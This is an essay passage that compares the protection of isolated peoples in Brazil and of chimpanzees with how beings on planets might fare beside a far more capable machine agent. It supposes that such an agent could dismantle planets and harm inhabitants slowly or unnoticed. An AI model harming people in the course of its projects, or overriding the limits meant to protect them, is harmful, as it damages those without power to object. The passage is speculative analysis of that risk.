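Many of the violations happen because the stronger side is divided. Loggers, missionaries and people seeking fame break rules that their own governments support. A powerful agent that controlled all its parts would not have that problem, but it could still fail in the other ways. The changes that Golden Kroner and colleagues counted were legal acts, and the Indian government itself planned the port on Great Nicobar.

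Disease is mostly a danger between beings with similar bodies, so machines would not infect a planet's inhabitants as people infect chimpanzees. But disease also helped create restraint in Brazil, because the harm was quick and obvious enough for the people causing it to notice. Builders whose projects harmed a planet slowly, or in ways they did not measure, might never notice the harm.

Isolated peoples also have connections to more powerful societies that the inhabitants of a planet inside a swarm would lack. Brazil's constitution treats them as citizens, and their Indigenous neighbours can speak for them in courts and elections. Chimpanzees have human sympathisers but no kin who can vote, so their experience is probably a better guide to how the planet's inhabitants would fare.

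Greater ability would also change the effects of distance. A more capable agent could watch a protected territory far better than Brazil can and stop every logger before he reached it. But it could also build a road or a mine anywhere it liked. Mountains, bad roads and dense forest have protected many places from people who would otherwise have used them, but they would not stop an agent able to take planets apart.
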